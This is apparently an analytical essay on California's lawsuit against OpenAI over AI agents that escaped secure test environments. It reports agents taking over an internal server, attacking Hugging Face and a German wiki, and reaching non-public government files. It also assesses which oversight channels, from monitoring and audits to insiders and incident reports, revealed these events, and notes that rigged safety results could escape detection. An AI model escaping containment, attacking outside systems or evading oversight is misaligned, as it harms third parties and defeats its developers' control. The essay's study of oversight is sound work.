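On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in state court in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it tested its models. According to the state, OpenAI repeatedly gave assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to prevent an escape. The state alleges that OpenAI instead broke its internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

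The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law, which covers misleading business practices. It also cites a public nuisance statute, which lets public authorities act against things that harm or endanger a whole community. Neither the caption nor the opening allegations mention SB 53. The state could still try to use SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition law generally treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

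California could win on these grounds without proving that OpenAI deceived an overseer. Under the unfair competition law, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone at OpenAI meant to mislead. Nuisance law concerns the danger, not what the company said about it. A victory for the state would therefore not by itself establish that OpenAI had knowingly deceived anyone.

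The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI reportedly told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that figure is accurate, a legal demand produced a count far higher than the handful of incidents that made headlines. But the count is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, because it might include both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that took over a server.

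OpenAI gave its own account of the main incident in an August report, before California sued. The report describes a test environment with several layers of security, which the agents defeated partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws in another company's software. OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", while California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The dates give each side some support. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen a particular unknown flaw. But by July 5 its staff knew that agents had taken over an internal server during a hacking test, and two days later the company resumed such tests with new protections. A court could use OpenAI's internal messages, which METR's review did not cover, to decide whether those protections were reasonable.

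California and OpenAI also describe the discovery differently. California says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, its own alert came on July 19, the day before the exchange of evidence. Both accounts are partly true, since Hugging Face's announcement came first but did not lead OpenAI to suspect its own agents. The complaint also refers to attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information", which appears to mean the Medicare portal. That portal publishes statistics, so the state may be overstating what was at risk there, although the agent did reach non-public files.

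No court has ruled on the state's claims.

### How each channel performed

An overseer would want a channel to reveal two things: what the agents did, and what people at OpenAI knew about it.

| Channel | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own monitoring | Partial: three alerts, none from the attack on Hugging Face | Good records, but OpenAI chose what to publish |
| Monitoring by victims and outside researchers | Good: Hugging Face, the German wiki, the Education Department site | Weak: visits to the wiki suggested that OpenAI knew |
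| Insiders | Partial: researchers told METR of a wider habit | Good, if Reuters' anonymous sources are right |
| Developer-arranged audit (METR) | Good, but six weeks after the attack | None: not among the agreed questions |
| Incident reports to authorities | Weak: one confirmed report, with no public details | Unclear |
| Independent re-testing | None: outsiders could not use the main model | None |

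The outsiders succeeded because the agents left traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face had its own logs, and anyone could read the wiki's edit history. They would have found nothing if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network. The attack of July 19 took place inside that network, and the public knows about it because OpenAI described it.

Insiders gave reporters the only evidence against OpenAI's account of what it knew. SB 53 does not protect statements to the press, so OpenAI could fire Reuters' sources without breaching the act, even if everything they said was true. The act might not have protected a report to the Attorney General either, because agents cheating on a German wiki hardly amount to a catastrophic risk, and it is unclear whether OpenAI broke any law.

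Incident reporting performed poorly in the United States because the law did not cover these events. OpenAI is not known to have broken it. Re-testing was similarly limited, because it can check the abilities of a model on sale but cannot be expected to reveal what a different model did in a company's laboratory in June.

Hugging Face's announcement and the match with OpenAI's evidence came before METR's review, and Reuters' report came before the Commission confirmed that it had received anything. Official action came last, when California sued in November. The Volkswagen case followed much the same order, with outside evidence emerging before the use of legal powers.

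### Failure to notice, slow disclosure and deception

OpenAI's failure to notice is the best documented of the three problems, because the company admits much of it. Staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July but did not understand them. Better monitoring and clearer rules about who must be told of an alert would help. A whistleblower law would not help much, because staff cannot report a problem they have not understood.

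The German wiki is the clearest case of slow disclosure, if Reuters' sources are right that officials knew for weeks. A reporting deadline would directly address such delays, provided the law covers incidents that injure nobody. The Medicare incident may also be a case of slow disclosure, or it may be another failure to notice.

Deception remains an allegation, and whether it occurred depends on what the people behind OpenAI's statements knew. Evidence on two points would come close to settling the matter. The first is whether OpenAI repeated its assurances about secure testing after July 5, and whether the people who approved those statements knew about the compromised server. The second is whether the staff who prepared the August 26 report knew about the wiki and discussed leaving it out. California says in its complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of an escape, a phrase that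 covers both carelessness, if the company missed the signs, and possible dishonesty, if it ignored them and went on reassuring the public.

The classification of a company's conduct can change as new evidence appears. Until September 4, an outsider would reasonably have classed OpenAI's conduct after July 20 as prompt disclosure following a bad failure to notice. Reuters' sources made that judgment look too generous, and a dated internal message could confirm or refute their account.

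One company's record is weak evidence of how other developers behave. OpenAI had an especially visible victim in July, and researchers then went looking for its agents, some of which had put the company's name in their usernames. Another developer's agents might have done as much without naming their developer. Anthropic found three intrusions of its own only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its logs, and The Decoder notes that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI may have had more incidents than its competitors, searched for them more thoroughly, or received more outside scrutiny.

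No one can calculate an incident rate either. Comparing OpenAI's 80 losses of control with Anthropic's 3 intrusions would require knowing how many agents each company ran, for how long and with how much freedom, and how thoroughly each searched for incidents. The METR review mentions a single set of experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. The rate would be much lower if the 80 incidents came from a hundred such sets rather than one.

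The incidents are also a poor test of whether anyone would catch a rigged safety result. When an agent attacks a website, the victim has evidence of the attack. If a developer reported a 99% block rate for a safeguard that really blocks 90%, no public complaint or edit history would expose it, and only company employees would have the relevant test logs.
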